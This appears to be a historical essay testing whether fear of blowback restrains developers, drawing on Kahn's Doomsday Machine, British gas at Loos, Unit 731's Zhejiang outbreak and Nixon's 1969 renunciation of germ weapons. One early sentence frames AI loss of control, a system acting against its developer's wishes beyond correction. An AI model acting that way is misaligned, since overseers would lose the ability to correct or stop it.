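# Does Fear of Blowback Restrain Developers from Building Uncontrollable Systems?

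## The claim and how it can be tested

Blowback is harm that a system does to those who built or released it, as when poison gas drifts back over the troops who opened the cylinders. The danger is greatest with uncontrollable systems, meaning those whose spread or effects the developer cannot reliably confine, direct or stop after release. The developer is whoever decides whether to build the system, and can be a state, a company, a team or a single person.

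A common argument holds that fear of blowback keeps people from building uncontrollable systems. In its strongest form, the argument is that nobody can count on such a system to spare its maker, so a developer who understands this has enough reason not to build one, even if it cares only about its own survival and comfort. No treaty, inspector or conscience is needed. Much of the argument's appeal is that it assumes so little about human nature, but it holds only if the developer knows about the danger, would suffer the harm itself, and stands to lose more than it gains.

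Writers on germ warfare were discussing the argument in the 1940s, and nuclear strategists took up a version of it around 1960. It now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence, where the feared outcome is loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes in ways the developer cannot correct or stop.

### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, gave the nuclear version its best-known form in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and in an essay for *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. Kahn asked readers to imagine that 10 billion dollars would buy a device able to destroy the earth. Its owner buries it thousands of feet underground and connects it to a computer that monitors sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over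 the country, the device goes off. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would therefore kill himself and his whole population.

Kahn then checked the machine against six qualities of a good deterrent. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) lists them from the book as frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. Kahn thought the machine would probably beat any existing or proposed deterrent on the first five. He considered even an accidental firing less likely than with scattered missile and bomber forces, because so simple a device has few buttons and few places where something can go wrong. He rejected the machine because it was not controllable. If deterrence failed even once, it would kill too many people, and nobody could intervene to stop it. Kahn thought that giving the trigger to national leaders instead of a computer would not help enough,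 since neither NATO nor the United States would spend billions to give a few individuals that kind of power over everyone alive.

Officials seemed to agree. Kahn had worried that "some overenthusiastic colonel" would formally request the device, but after two years of briefings he reported that almost everyone rejected it. The exceptions were certain scientists and engineers intent on making deterrence as effective as possible, and Kahn found their interest disquieting.

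This looks like good evidence that fear of blowback restrains developers, but Kahn's own explanation was more mixed. He mentioned the repugnance that practical men feel for a device aimed at their own population, in a passage reprinted in Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). But his main reason was that the United States and the Soviet Union were both satisfied powers, one because it had so much and the other because it expected to get more without running great risks. A desperate or very ambitious state might judge differently, and Kahn thought this could become the most important problem within one to three decades. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, was more pessimistic. In the foreword to the same issue of Daedalus, he wrote that engineers could now build almost anything they could think of, and that competition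 between the two powers appeared to push them into building all of it, however horrible.

Something like a test of Kahn's prediction came in 1985. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes an internal Soviet document from that year in which Oleg Belyakov, a Central Committee official, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory strike. The top command would switch the system on in a crisis and notify the adversary. Unlike Kahn's device, it would have fired ordinary missiles at an enemy, but it too took the last decision away from people. The Soviet Union never built it. Perimeter, the system that many accounts confuse with it, used rockets to transmit launch orders if other lines failed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, commenting on a press report about the supposed "Dead Hand", described a man in a hidden bunker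 with a launch button. The two accounts differ on what existed, but both include a human being in the launch process. Kahn's forecast held up, but fear of blowback may not have been the reason, since Belyakov was complaining of neglect and officials neglect proposals for many reasons.

### The boomerang argument about germs

The biological version of the claim is older. In *Peace or Pestilence* (1949), Theodor Rosebury, a bacteriologist who had worked in the American wartime germ programme, noted that some people called germ warfare worse than atomic warfare, while others said nobody would use it because "it would backfire too badly on anyone who tried it". Later writers call the second claim the boomerang argument.

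The US government's advisers had not relied on fear of blowback as a restraint. Rosebury quotes a committee of scientists that told Washington in February 1942 to assume that a nation at war would vigorously employ any method that seemed to offer an advantage. *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare*, the official account of the wartime programme by its director, George Merck, does address the danger to the attacker. It concludes that any power using such weapons would have to possess protection against its own agents. Merck treated blowback as a problem for the designers to solve rather than a reason to stop.

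Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, lists three ways to reduce the risk of blowback from biological weapons. Attackers can vaccinate their own troops beforehand, attack far from friendly forces, or choose germs that are short-lived or do not pass between people. According to Jonathan Tucker's *Biological warfare* (2000), a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the historian Ed Regis argued that the "boomerang" objection, that germs could spread back to the attacker, does not apply when bombers or ballistic missiles deliver them at long range.

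Distance protects an attacker well from a drifting cloud but poorly from a contagious agent, because travellers can carry the disease back to the country that released it. The boomerang argument therefore still applies to contagious agents. *The Covid19 pandemic in the nexus of biological weapons control*, a German paper from 2020, calls the Covid-19 virus militarily useless because it spreads without control and an attacker could not shield its own soldiers or population. The paper allows one exception, a terrorist group that does not have to care what happens to its own supporters and recruits. An attacker with a working vaccine would be a second exception, so the argument's force depends on both the germ and the attacker.

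### How harm returns, and what counts as restraint

Harm can come back to a developer in four ways:

- The system strikes its maker directly.
- It escapes by accident, perhaps from a laboratory or a test site, before anyone has decided to use it.
- Other people copy or steal it and turn it on the developer.
- The victims retaliate with whatever weapons they have.

Blowback here includes direct strikes, escapes, and copying or theft, but not retaliation or political damage, such as the loss of allies or of an election. The distinction matters because a perfectly accurate bomb is as likely to provoke retaliation as an inaccurate one, so a state's restraint for fear of retaliation is not evidence that lack of control deters anyone.

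Kahn had noticed that decision-makers make this distinction themselves. Alongside the Doomsday Machine, he described a "Suicide Pact Machine", under which each side stands ready to destroy the other and neither builds any real defences. He wrote in Daedalus that its great advantage was that nobody would be killed by their own equipment. Policy-makers talked as if they would rather have the other side kill them, though intellectuals might see no difference. By Kahn's account, NATO had half-intentionally made the suicide pact its policy, while hardly anyone wanted the Doomsday Machine.

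Spillover is harm to anyone who was not the target. It is also blowback only if the developer is among those harmed.

Restraint can also take three different forms. A developer can decline to build a system, build a version that it can confine, or build the system and not use it. A government that stockpiles anthrax and never uses it has shown the third kind, but the anthrax can still leak or be stolen. Kahn recommended the second kind for nuclear forces. He wanted their owners to be so afraid of an accidental war that, as Wohlstetter quotes him, they would accept large running costs and weaker forces to make one less likely. Such fear leads owners to add locks and double checks, but they keep the weapons.

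### The calculation for a developer without rivals

The strong claim rests on a comparison between gain and expected loss. A developer with no rivals, interested only in itself, should

build if B > p × L

where B is the gain from building, p is the chance of disaster, and L is what the developer itself would lose in one. L is not the loss to the world. Suppose B is 10, p is 0.1 and L is 150, in any unit that suits all of them. The expected loss is 0.1 × 150 = 15, which exceeds 10, so the developer abstains. With these stakes the break-even point is a chance of disaster of 10 ÷ 150, or about 6.7 per cent.

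Kahn's remark about satisfied powers fits the formula. A rich and secure state has a large L, and a small B because it expects to do well anyway. The reverse is true for a desperate state. In the strongest version of the claim, L is so large that no gain could match it, so any chance of disaster above zero should be enough to stop the project.

If the developer in the example puts p, the chance of disaster, at 0.05, the expected loss falls to 7.5 and it builds, even if the actual danger hasn't changed. Daniel Ellsberg, who helped draft American nuclear war plans in the early 1960s, thinks American planners made a mistake of this kind. Kahn had been confident that no nation would build a Doomsday Machine inadvertently. Ellsberg, in *Omnicide*, replies that the United States and Russia each have one, and that the United States did not set out to get it. The planners had not accounted for smoke.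 Soot from hundreds of burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight for a decade or more and ruin harvests everywhere, including in the country that fired first. Until the first papers on this "nuclear winter" appeared in 1983, the planners had in effect put the chance of their own weapons starving their own people at zero.

Ignorance cannot be the full explanation, however, because both countries kept their forces after 1983. Ellsberg says that most of the planning system he knew is still in place, and that even a fraction of today's smaller arsenals could cause a nuclear winter.

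The answer also reverses when the losses fall on others. Suppose total damage is still 150 and p is still 0.1, but only a third of the damage, 50, falls on the developer. Its own expected loss is 5, so it builds, although the world's expected loss of 15 exceeds the gain of 10. With these figures, the developer abstains only if it would bear more than two-thirds of the damage. In another example from American war planning, Ellsberg recalls in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated an American first strike would kill roughly 600 million people. Fallout might kill 100 million people in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least another 100 million in mostly neutral countries near the Soviet bloc and China. Strikes on the submarine pens at Leningrad would wipe out Finland. The planners knew about this harm. Washington would have felt part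 of the loss of its West European allies, but Finnish deaths would have added very little to an American L.

A similar gap can exist within a single country, between its leaders and its population. Kahn observed in passing that deterrents mostly destroy populations rather than decision-makers. The decision depends on L as the decision-maker perceives it, and a leader with a deep shelter may have a smaller L than the nation does.

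Precautions can also change the decision. Suppose safeguards reduce the gain by 2, to 8, and cut the chance of disaster from 0.1 to 0.03, which lowers the expected loss to 4.5. A developer who would have abstained now goes ahead, so fear has changed the system's design without preventing its construction. Some safeguards protect only the developer. Vaccinating troops, for example, makes a germ attack safer for the attacker but not for anyone else. Rivals also affect the calculation, because a developer who abstains may still suffer the disaster if someone else causes it.

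### Testing the claim against the record

The formula gives the conditions under which fear ought to restrain a developer. Testing whether it did means answering three questions in each case: was the fear on record before the decision, did the decision match it, and would other reasons have been enough? The date matters because a developer that stopped for financial or political reasons can later claim it was being prudent. The question about other reasons is usually the hardest. Officials recoiled from the Doomsday Machine in Kahn's briefings, and neither superpower built one, so the first two answers are yes. But the machine was also expensive, and both powers were content to rely on other weapons. Fear of blowback may have been enough by itself, but we can't tell from Kahn's account. The motives behind the American decision to give up germ weapons in 1969 are similarly hard to separate.

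The records are often poor. Koblentz points out that secrecy makes the motives behind biological programmes hard to study, and that states have an incentive to misdescribe those motives. In 1995 Iraq claimed it had developed its strategic chemical and biological weapons as a deterrent, but United Nations inspectors found evidence that it had also planned to use them in surprise attacks. Private papers from before a decision therefore deserve more weight than speeches made after it.

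Selection bias may also make the known cases understate restraint. A weapon that somebody builds leaves factories, budgets, test reports and sometimes victims, but an idea dropped after one uneasy conversation leaves almost no record. Archives are unlikely to include someone like Kahn's colonel, who never sent in his request. If fear of blowback mostly stops projects at that early stage, historians will mainly find the cases in which it failed.

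Two other distortions have the opposite effect and make restraint look more common than it is. A secret programme can look like restraint until somebody exposes it, and a state that could not have built a system may look as if it chose not to. Kahn gave the difficulty of building a Doomsday Machine as one reason why nobody would build one by accident. The known cases can still refute the strong claim, because a single developer who recorded the fear and built the system regardless shows that fear is not always enough to stop a project. But they cannot show how often it is enough, since nobody knows how many projects ended before anyone wrote them down.

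## Loos 1915 and Zhejiang 1942: weapons that struck the army using them

On 25 September 1915, near the mining town of Loos in northern France, British officers warned that the wind was wrong for releasing chlorine. Their commanders ordered them to release it anyway, and the gas harmed British troops. In 1942, Japanese troops in the Chinese province of Zhejiang fell ill from germs that their own side had spread. Both armies had time to reconsider afterwards, so the two cases also show what developers do after their own weapon has harmed them.

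### Why the British released chlorine in a weak wind

Germany had opened the gas war five months earlier with a chlorine cloud at Ypres, in Belgium, despite the risk of blowback if the Allies copied the weapon. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army on the Western Front, worried that the Allies would answer with gas of their own and use it more effectively, because the wind there blows mostly from the west. Rudolf Binding, a German officer, wrote in his diary two days after the attack that the whole world would rage about it "and then imitate us". The Allies did copy the weapon, and they used it more than Germany did. Of the 220 gas-cloud attacks between April 1915 and November 1918, Britain launched 150, Germany 50 and France 20.

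The British cabinet met several times before approving a reply in kind. Sir Douglas Haig, whose First Army was to attack at Loos, had not wanted to fight there. *Haig and the Battle of Loos* (Crook, 2015) draws on Haig's diary to describe the pressure from the French and from Lord Kitchener, the Secretary of State for War, who insisted on the attack. Haig also thought he had too little artillery, and *Scotland's regiments suffered heavily in the great advance* (Patrick) explains the gas as a way to make up for the missing guns. After watching a successful trial in August, Haig argued that without gas he would have to attack on narrower fronts, where the Germans could concentrate their fire, and would lose many men for little ground. The benefit he expected from the gas, B in the formula, therefore included saving British lives.

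The plan called for about 5,500 cylinders holding 150 tons of chlorine, although *The Battle of Loos, 1915* gives 5,100 cylinders and 140 tons. Forecasters had promised Haig good weather, but Charles Foulkes, the engineer officer in charge of the gas companies, noted in his diary that the wind was almost calm and "very unfavourable for a gas attack". According to History Learning's *The Battle of Loos*, the order to release the gas went out at 5.15 a.m., and when the front line reported that the air was too still, Haig told the officers there to go ahead. The release began at 5.50. In the 2nd Division, at the northern end of the line, the officer responsible for the gas would not release it until he received a direct order, according to the military history site Forces War Records. Hubert Gough, the division's corps commander, overruled the engineers who warned him about the wind.

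Foulkes explained in the same diary entry that the battle could not wait. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, had already put it off several times, French armies were attacking on the same day, and the British infantry was due to leave its trenches at 6.30. The people who objected were standing next to the cylinders, while Haig's headquarters, by Crook's account, was about 11 miles from the battlefield. Haig would certainly have counted gassed soldiers as a loss, but he was not going to breathe the chlorine himself, and he was weighing that loss against the soldiers he expected to lose by attacking without gas.

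### What the gas did to British troops

In the southern part of the attack, the gas helped two British divisions break into the German trenches, and one of them took Loos. In the north, it blew back over the 2nd Division, which had to halt.

*The Battle of Loos, 1915* puts British gas casualties at 2,632. Another count gives 2,639 casualties and seven deaths for the first three days, and the National Army Museum's *Battle of Loos* gives around 2,600 casualties, with very few deaths. Britain lost about 59,000 men killed, wounded or missing in the whole battle, so its own gas caused fewer than one in twenty of its casualties.

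Even that may overstate what the wind did, because some of the harm came from faulty equipment. In a report on the 12th Battalion of the Highland Light Infantry, which appears in The National Archives' *Gas attack*, an officer wrote that two or three cylinders had burst, several more had leaked, and the escaping gas had caused several casualties. There is also some doubt about how many of the men had inhaled gas. Beds at War's *Information Regarding Asphyxiating Gas* (2015) transcribes a headquarters paper of October 1915 in which the army claimed that nearly all the men who reported sick from gas were frightened or out of breath from running and needed no treatment, and that a good many of them were habitual malingerers. But headquarters was writing to restore the troops' confidence in gas, so it had a motive to play down the injuries.

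### How the British changed their methods

The same paper acknowledged "a certain amount of doubt and misgiving" among the troops about using gas. It recommended more practice with the gas helmet, which it described as an absolute protection if properly worn. The officer of the Highland Light Infantry had likewise blamed his casualties on carelessness, reasoning that the helmets worked. Neither document raised the possibility of giving up gas.

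The failure did Haig no visible harm. Crook points out that Haig's diary entry called the day "very satisfactory on the whole" and left out the gas that had blown back in the north. The later argument in London was about reserves that had arrived too late. Haig blamed his superior, Sir John French, for the delay and replaced him in December.

British engineers fitted rubber connections to the cylinders to stop the leaks. The army kept using cylinders for the rest of the war, even though the infantry hated carrying them into the trenches, feared accidents, and knew that German guns would open fire whenever the gas appeared. The British knew how this method could go wrong but judged that it would work on most days, and it suited an army with the prevailing wind behind it and too few shells.

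The British also added methods that depended less on the wind. From 1917 they used large numbers of Livens projectors, a cheap type of launcher, to throw drums of gas into the German lines. By the Armistice, gas shells made up about a quarter of British artillery ammunition. In 1918 Foulkes made cylinder attacks safer by pulling the infantry out of the front line and releasing the gas from railway wagons further back.

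The memory of Loos does not explain all of these changes. Shells and projectors also gave surprise, range and a denser cloud on the target, so a commander who had never seen gas blow back would still have wanted them. Every major army moved towards shells, including the Germans, who had been firing irritant gas from guns before Ypres. The rubber connections and the withdrawal of the infantry are better evidence that fear of blowback shaped the design, since their main purpose was to protect British troops.

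As the British got better at confining gas, they used much more of it. Foulkes's brigade delivered about 5,700 tons over the whole war, nearly forty times the amount planned for Loos, not counting gas fired by the artillery. *Seeking Victory on the Western Front*, a Wilson Quarterly review of a book by the historian Albert Palazzo, describes how the British methodically worked gas into their doctrine and training. In 1919 they dropped gas from aircraft on the Bolsheviks in Russia.

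The Germans made the same mistake seven months after Loos, a mile away at Hulluch. On 27 April 1916 they cancelled the release on one Bavarian regiment's front because the wind might have carried the gas over a neighbouring division. Two days later higher command ordered the regiment to release its gas in an unfavourable wind, despite protests from local officers. The cloud turned round, and the regiment recorded 286 gas casualties, of whom 163 died. Estimates of gas casualties across all the German units involved run to about 1,500. In Russia's second gas attack of the war, all the casualties were Russian. Russia and Germany also kept using gas, and by 1917 both relied mainly on shells to deliver it on the Eastern Front.

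In the Second World War, the main European powers stockpiled gas but did not use it against each other. Fear that the enemy would retaliate with gas explains this restraint better than fear of losing control of a drifting cloud, because shells and aircraft could by then deliver gas well away from the user's own trenches.

### Unit 731 and the Zhejiang campaign

Unit 731 was the best-known part of a secret Japanese germ warfare network led by Shiro Ishii, an army doctor. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, puts the network's staff at 10,045 by the end of 1939. Its researchers experimented on prisoners, and specialists widely accept that they killed about 3,000 people at the main site in Manchuria. Tsuneishi repeats a story that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, first convinced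 Ishii that Japan needed germ weapons.

An early trial had already harmed the Japanese side. In August 1939, during a border war with the Soviet Union, Ishii's men contaminated a river that Soviet troops drew water from. Tsuneishi thinks few Soviet soldiers fell ill, but at least one Japanese soldier caught typhoid during the operation and died. The network went on to attack Chinese cities from the air. In October 1940, it started a plague outbreak in Ningbo that killed 106 people.

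Ishii concluded from these attacks that spreading an infectious disease on purpose was harder than he had once thought, and he told his superior so in February 1941. At Changde, later that year, Chinese precautions kept casualties in single figures. On Tsuneishi's account, then, the worry before 1942 was that the germs would do too little, not that they would cause blowback.

In the spring of 1942, Japan launched a ground offensive in Zhejiang, and Ishii's units used germs, mainly cholera, on the scale of a combat operation. Japanese troops then overran areas that their own side had contaminated. Tsuneishi reports more than 10,000 casualties and more than 1,700 deaths, mostly from cholera, with some dysentery and plague. He says all the victims were Japanese soldiers, but this can be true only of the people in that count, which has no figure for the Chinese who lived there. Chinese casualties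 remain very hard to establish.

Tsuneishi's evidence for both numbers is the testimony of one Japanese medic, whom American forces captured and interrogated in late 1944. The medic said casualties had risen above 10,000 within a very short time. He had seen the number of deaths in statistics at the Nanjing headquarters of the army's water purification department, the cover name for the germ warfare units. He believed the true number was considerably higher, because officials commonly reduced unpleasant figures.

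The medic was well placed to know, since the Nanjing unit had served as the forward base for the attacks. But he was recalling a document two years later, as a prisoner, and his figures are hard to check because the Japanese authorities destroyed military records after the surrender. The number of deaths is the better supported of the two, because he named where he had seen it. EBSCO's *Unit 731*, an encyclopedia entry, gives only "more than one thousand" soldiers infected with cholera in 1942. Cholera was the main disease, so the omission of other diseases cannot explain why this figure is so much lower than the medic's.

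Armies of the period also caught cholera and dysentery naturally, so Ishii's attacks may not have caused all the illness in Zhejiang. Tucker, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, cites Regis as saying that epidemic disease killed more soldiers than combat did until the Second World War. A serious outbreak among Japanese troops seems likely, especially given how the army reacted, but the figure of 10,000 is one witness's rough claim.

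### What Japan did after the outbreak

According to Tsuneishi, the army's general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons after Zhejiang, and the attacks that Ishii's network had been making from Nanjing since 1940 ended in 1942. This was the closest either army came to abstaining. It was restraint of the third kind, since Japan kept the weapons but stopped using them on that scale. But the earlier attacks had also disappointed the army, and the general staff doubted that the weapons worked, so it might have lost confidence in them even if no Japanese soldier had fallen ill.

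The research continued, and the network came under pressure to find a method that would keep Japanese troops safe and strike the enemy harder and more reliably. It settled on bombs and shells, which let the attackers stay at a distance, and had a new bomb ready by the end of 1944. Early in 1945, Unit 731 stepped up its preparations to use the bomb.

The new bomb did not fix the problem in Zhejiang, where soldiers had fallen ill because they marched into a contaminated area. They could do the same after a bomb attack. Tsuneishi writes that only better communication among the troops could prevent another such disaster. This was awkward for a secret programme because it meant telling ordinary units where the germs were.

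Another way to avoid the problem was to attack a place no Japanese soldier would enter. EBSCO describes plans to spread plague in the United States, using balloons sent across the Pacific or aircraft flown over American cities. Japan surrendered in August 1945 without carrying them out. The distance would have kept Japanese troops off the contaminated ground, but plague can pass from person to person, so an epidemic might still have reached Japan. American weapon designers later avoided that risk by choosing germs that do not spread between people.

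## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969–1970

By 1969 the United States had worked on germ weapons for more than twenty-five years, and those it had built for use against people relied on diseases that don't normally spread from person to person. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced germ weapons, saying among other things that their use could have uncontrollable consequences. The government later declassified many papers from the review behind the announcement, so researchers can compare Nixon's public reasons with the ones his advisers gave him in private.

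### An arsenal of diseases that do not spread between people

The Army Chemical Corps ran the programme from three main sites: a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a testing ground at Dugway in Utah and a factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas (Tucker and Mahan, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, 2009). According to Jonathan Tucker's earlier review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the Army had by then made weapons from five germs that infect people. Anthrax and tularemia bacteria were meant to kill, while brucellosis bacteria, the Q fever organism and Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus were meant to make people too ill to fight. The Army also stocked two toxins, which are nonliving poisons produced by living things.

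Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the government's arms control agency, told a Senate committee on 30 April 1969 that the military considered only diseases "believed to be incapable of man-to-man transmission". He explained that an attacker would not want an epidemic to spread outside the target area (Meselson, *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*).

This is restraint of the second kind, building a version that the developer can confine, and it came well before the decision to give the weapons up. Fear of blowback was probably part of the reason. An army that means to occupy the ground it has attacked, as Japan's did in Zhejiang, is better off using a disease that doesn't spread beyond its first victims. But planners could have adopted the same rule for other reasons. Contagion makes it harder to predict how many people an attack will disable,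 and an epidemic could reach allies and neutrals even if it never reached Americans. Meselson did not tell the senators which of these reasons had mattered most.

The rule did not extend to crops, where the designers treated contagion as an advantage rather than a fault. The Army also kept wheat rust, a fungal disease. Like the other agents, it decayed in storage, and replacing 16 tons of it each year cost $800,000, according to a summary by the staff of the National Security Council, the president's forum for defence and foreign policy. Meselson pointed out that an attacker might need very little of an anti-crop agent because it spreads by itself. The United States grows a great deal of wheat, so a disease that spreads from field to field was not obviously safe for it to make.

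The rule also did not limit the area a weapon could affect. The Army could hope that the disease would not spread beyond the people who breathed the cloud, but one cloud could cover several cities. In 1964, in a series of night trials in the Pacific called Shady Grove, a jet sprayed infectious bacteria upwind of five tugboats carrying caged monkeys. According to Tucker's review, the largest cloud was 32 miles long and drifted more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

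Meselson doubted that anyone could count on even that much. He said scientists thought certain diseases would not spread from one person to another, "although we are not absolutely sure". A sprayed germ enters through the lungs, a rare route of infection for most diseases and one that doctors know much less about. A large attack would also expose birds, rodents and insects, and the germ might later emerge from them or from the human victims more persistent, more contagious and more dangerous than before. He thought the risk would be greater in populated regions than in desolate ones, and perhaps greater with viruses than with bacteria, but he said nobody could evaluate it with any confidence, which left p in the formula unknown. Still, he called even the field testing of live germ weapons a menace to the whole human species, so L might include everyone.

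### From Laird's request to the November report

On the day Meselson testified, Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, for a review of chemical and biological weapons. Laird's stated reason was that he expected criticism of the programmes to grow (Wampler, 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). The review therefore began as a response to a political problem. Critics were already attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and there had been several accidents and disputes over the testing, transport and storage of chemical weapons.

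Kissinger ordered the study, National Security Study Memorandum 59, on 28 May. The Pentagon's contribution was late. *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the U.S. State Department's list of the official papers, shows that Kissinger had to extend the deadline to 5 October. Within the Pentagon, Laird's office wanted to keep only defensive research, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the weapons.

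The scientists around the president were more united. His Science Advisory Committee had recommended in a study that the United States renounce offensive germ warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, sent Kissinger these recommendations with his endorsement on 22 October. Wampler adds that Meselson had given Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, studies arguing that germ weapons carried high risks and had limited uses.

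At the end of October the National Security Council staff summarised the arguments ahead of a meeting of senior officials. They described germ weapons as "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could be confident of confining the effects even within a large target area, and as "relatively unreliable", because the effects were hard to predict. Germ weapons were also slow to take effect and would add little to an all-out nuclear war, so the staff concluded that lethal germs had no clearly defined military use. In this argument, lack of control is a defect in the weapon itself, since a weapon that might infect too many people or too few works poorly even if the disease never comes near the country that used it.

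The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) contains the minutes of the officials' meeting on 30 October. Kissinger asked why anyone would need germs in a war that had already gone nuclear. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, replied that it depended on how much destruction one wanted and gave Western Europe as an example, presumably meaning territory that Soviet forces had overrun. Kissinger then asked whether they could be sure that an epidemic in Western Europe would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy answered that the population could be prepared.

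Vannoy's answer was odd, because he could have said that the Army had picked germs that do not cause epidemics. Instead, he treated an epidemic as something that preparation could manage, much as George Merck had in the 1940s. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, also implied that the germs were contagious when he said a good chemical incapacitant would be more useful than a biological one, partly because it would not be contagious. According to the minutes, nobody corrected either man, so the officials deciding the arsenal's future may not have had its main safety feature clearly in mind. Kissinger had asked about disease spreading from one part of Europe to another, not about it reaching the United States.

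*US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the full options paper from the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, followed on 10 November. It gave three arguments for keeping lethal germs: they might deter other countries from using theirs, the United States could not rebuild its capability within the likely warning time if it gave it up, and keeping the option cost very little. The first argument it gave against keeping them was that control over the area affected was uncertain. Other arguments were that the country did not need lethal germs to deter a germ attack, and that having them limited its freedom in arms control talks.

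A footnote qualified the objection about control. It said that the agents needed large safety zones, but that tests so far showed control was possible "under other than a strategic attack". A strategic attack is one on a country's cities and population, and the National Security Council staff had described lethal germs as generally strategic weapons, useful only against populations. So even the officials who trusted the field tests did not claim that lethal germs could be controlled in the main use the staff saw for them.

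The same drafters put the cost of the biological programme at $36.4 million a year: $29.4 million for research and testing, $5.5 million for the pilot factory, and $1.5 million for replacing decayed stocks. Keeping weapons thus added only about $7 million a year to the cost of research. For this money, the country had only eight aircraft spray devices, no missile that could deliver germs, and no large stock of dried agent. Vannoy had told the October meeting that there were no militarily significant quantities of lethal germs. By Wampler's account, the stocks that the Pentagon later made plans to destroy included just over 200 pounds of anthrax.

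### The meeting of 18 November

On 17 November Kissinger sent Nixon a briefing for the next day's meeting of the National Security Council, telling him that he needed to read only his talking points and a short paper on the issues. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints the short paper, which is probably the best guide to what Nixon knew about the arguments. Kissinger listed four points in favour of keeping research only:

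- Nuclear weapons already deterred a strategic germ attack.
- The control and effectiveness of germ weapons were uncertain, and so was the value of incapacitating germs for deterrence or retaliation.
- Using germs first could lead to escalation, and most nations would consider it illegal.
- Research would protect the country against technological surprise.

Fear of losing control of a disease is at most part of the second point. Kissinger recommended that Nixon keep defensive research and only as much offensive research as was needed to avoid surprise. He noted that every agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed.

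Nixon opened the meeting by saying that the subject was unpleasant and that they had little real knowledge of it. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the main value of the biological weapons programme was deterrence. He argued that the programme was cheap, that being unable to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe, and that nobody could verify what an enemy had. The factory at Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two or three years. In the part of the discussion about biological weapons, Wheeler did not say that they were dangerous to their owner.

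DuBridge first doubted the military value of biological weapons, since an attack might take two weeks to show and a retaliatory attack with them another two weeks to work. Then he told Nixon, "We don't know how it spreads and we are unsure about possible epidemics." This is the clearest statement of the fear in the minutes. He made it a week before the announcement, so the answer to the first of the three questions is yes, the fear was clearly on record before the decision. But DuBridge immediately repeated that the retaliatory value was not great, and Nixon next asked what research a British draft treaty would allow.

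Wheeler soon conceded that the Joint Chiefs did not feel as strongly about biological weapons as about chemical ones, and said they wanted a minimal defensive research programme. Laird's main concern was also chemical weapons. He complained that officials kept grouping the two kinds together, which led people who opposed germ warfare to also oppose chemical weapons, which the country needed for deterrence. He said germs had no deterrent quality, and proposed renouncing them while continuing immunisation and research.

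A week later the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) put the decision into force. The United States renounced both lethal and incapacitating germ weapons, limited itself to research for defence, and told the Pentagon to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. This was restraint of the first kind, since the country would no longer make the weapons. Kissinger, who signed the memorandum, still allowed scientists to study the offensive uses of germs where this was necessary for defence.

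### Reasons that did not depend on an epidemic

The decision was consistent with a fear of blowback, but officials also had many other reasons for it. Kissinger cited nuclear weapons first in his briefing, and several people had made the same case in more detail. Meselson had told the senators that germs were "ridiculous weapons" to use against a nuclear power. Germs take days to kill and do not damage missiles, so the victim would have time to launch every missile it had. Two years of secret analysis would not have changed this argument, which applies even to a germ that its owner can control perfectly.

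The remaining military uses were few and rather strained. Vannoy's example was an island that American troops wanted to capture. Within two to four days, an incapacitating germ would give the defenders a high fever lasting a week to ten days. Kissinger asked whether it might kill people who were already weak, and Vannoy acknowledged that some children, elderly people and patients with other illnesses might die. Only the Joint Chiefs found the island argument persuasive. Kissinger later told Nixon's meeting that the country's existing incapacitant would kill anyone who didn't have two nurses.

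Another possible reason was fear that poorer countries would copy the weapons. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire germ weapons before nuclear ones. Tucker's review finds it plausible that American planners worried about a "poor man's atomic bomb" that would offset their nuclear advantage, and that Nixon was sending other governments a misleading message that germs were not worth the effort. Harm from copies counts as blowback, but it does not depend on a disease running out of control, and a controllable germ would be more tempting to copy. The documents give this motive only modest support. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group wrote that if the United States gave up lethal germs, it would be in the country's interest to get others to do the same. That explains why Washington supported a treaty after deciding to stop, but it is weaker evidence of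 why Washington stopped.

Public opinion mattered from Laird's first memorandum onward. The National Security Council staff judged that keeping a full biological weapons capability would do unacceptable political damage and bring no military advantage to offset it. At the November meeting, Nixon called the public relations side very important and asked for a positive statement. The day after the announcement, according to Wampler, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, could not have achieved it. Tucker adds that Nixon may have hoped to draw attention away from the U.S. use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

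Laird's wish to protect the chemical arsenal was another reason to give up biological weapons. He had wanted for months to stop officials from using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare", and the first item in Nixon's decision abolished it. The armed services wanted nerve gas but had little desire for biological weapons, and giving those up made nerve gas easier to defend.

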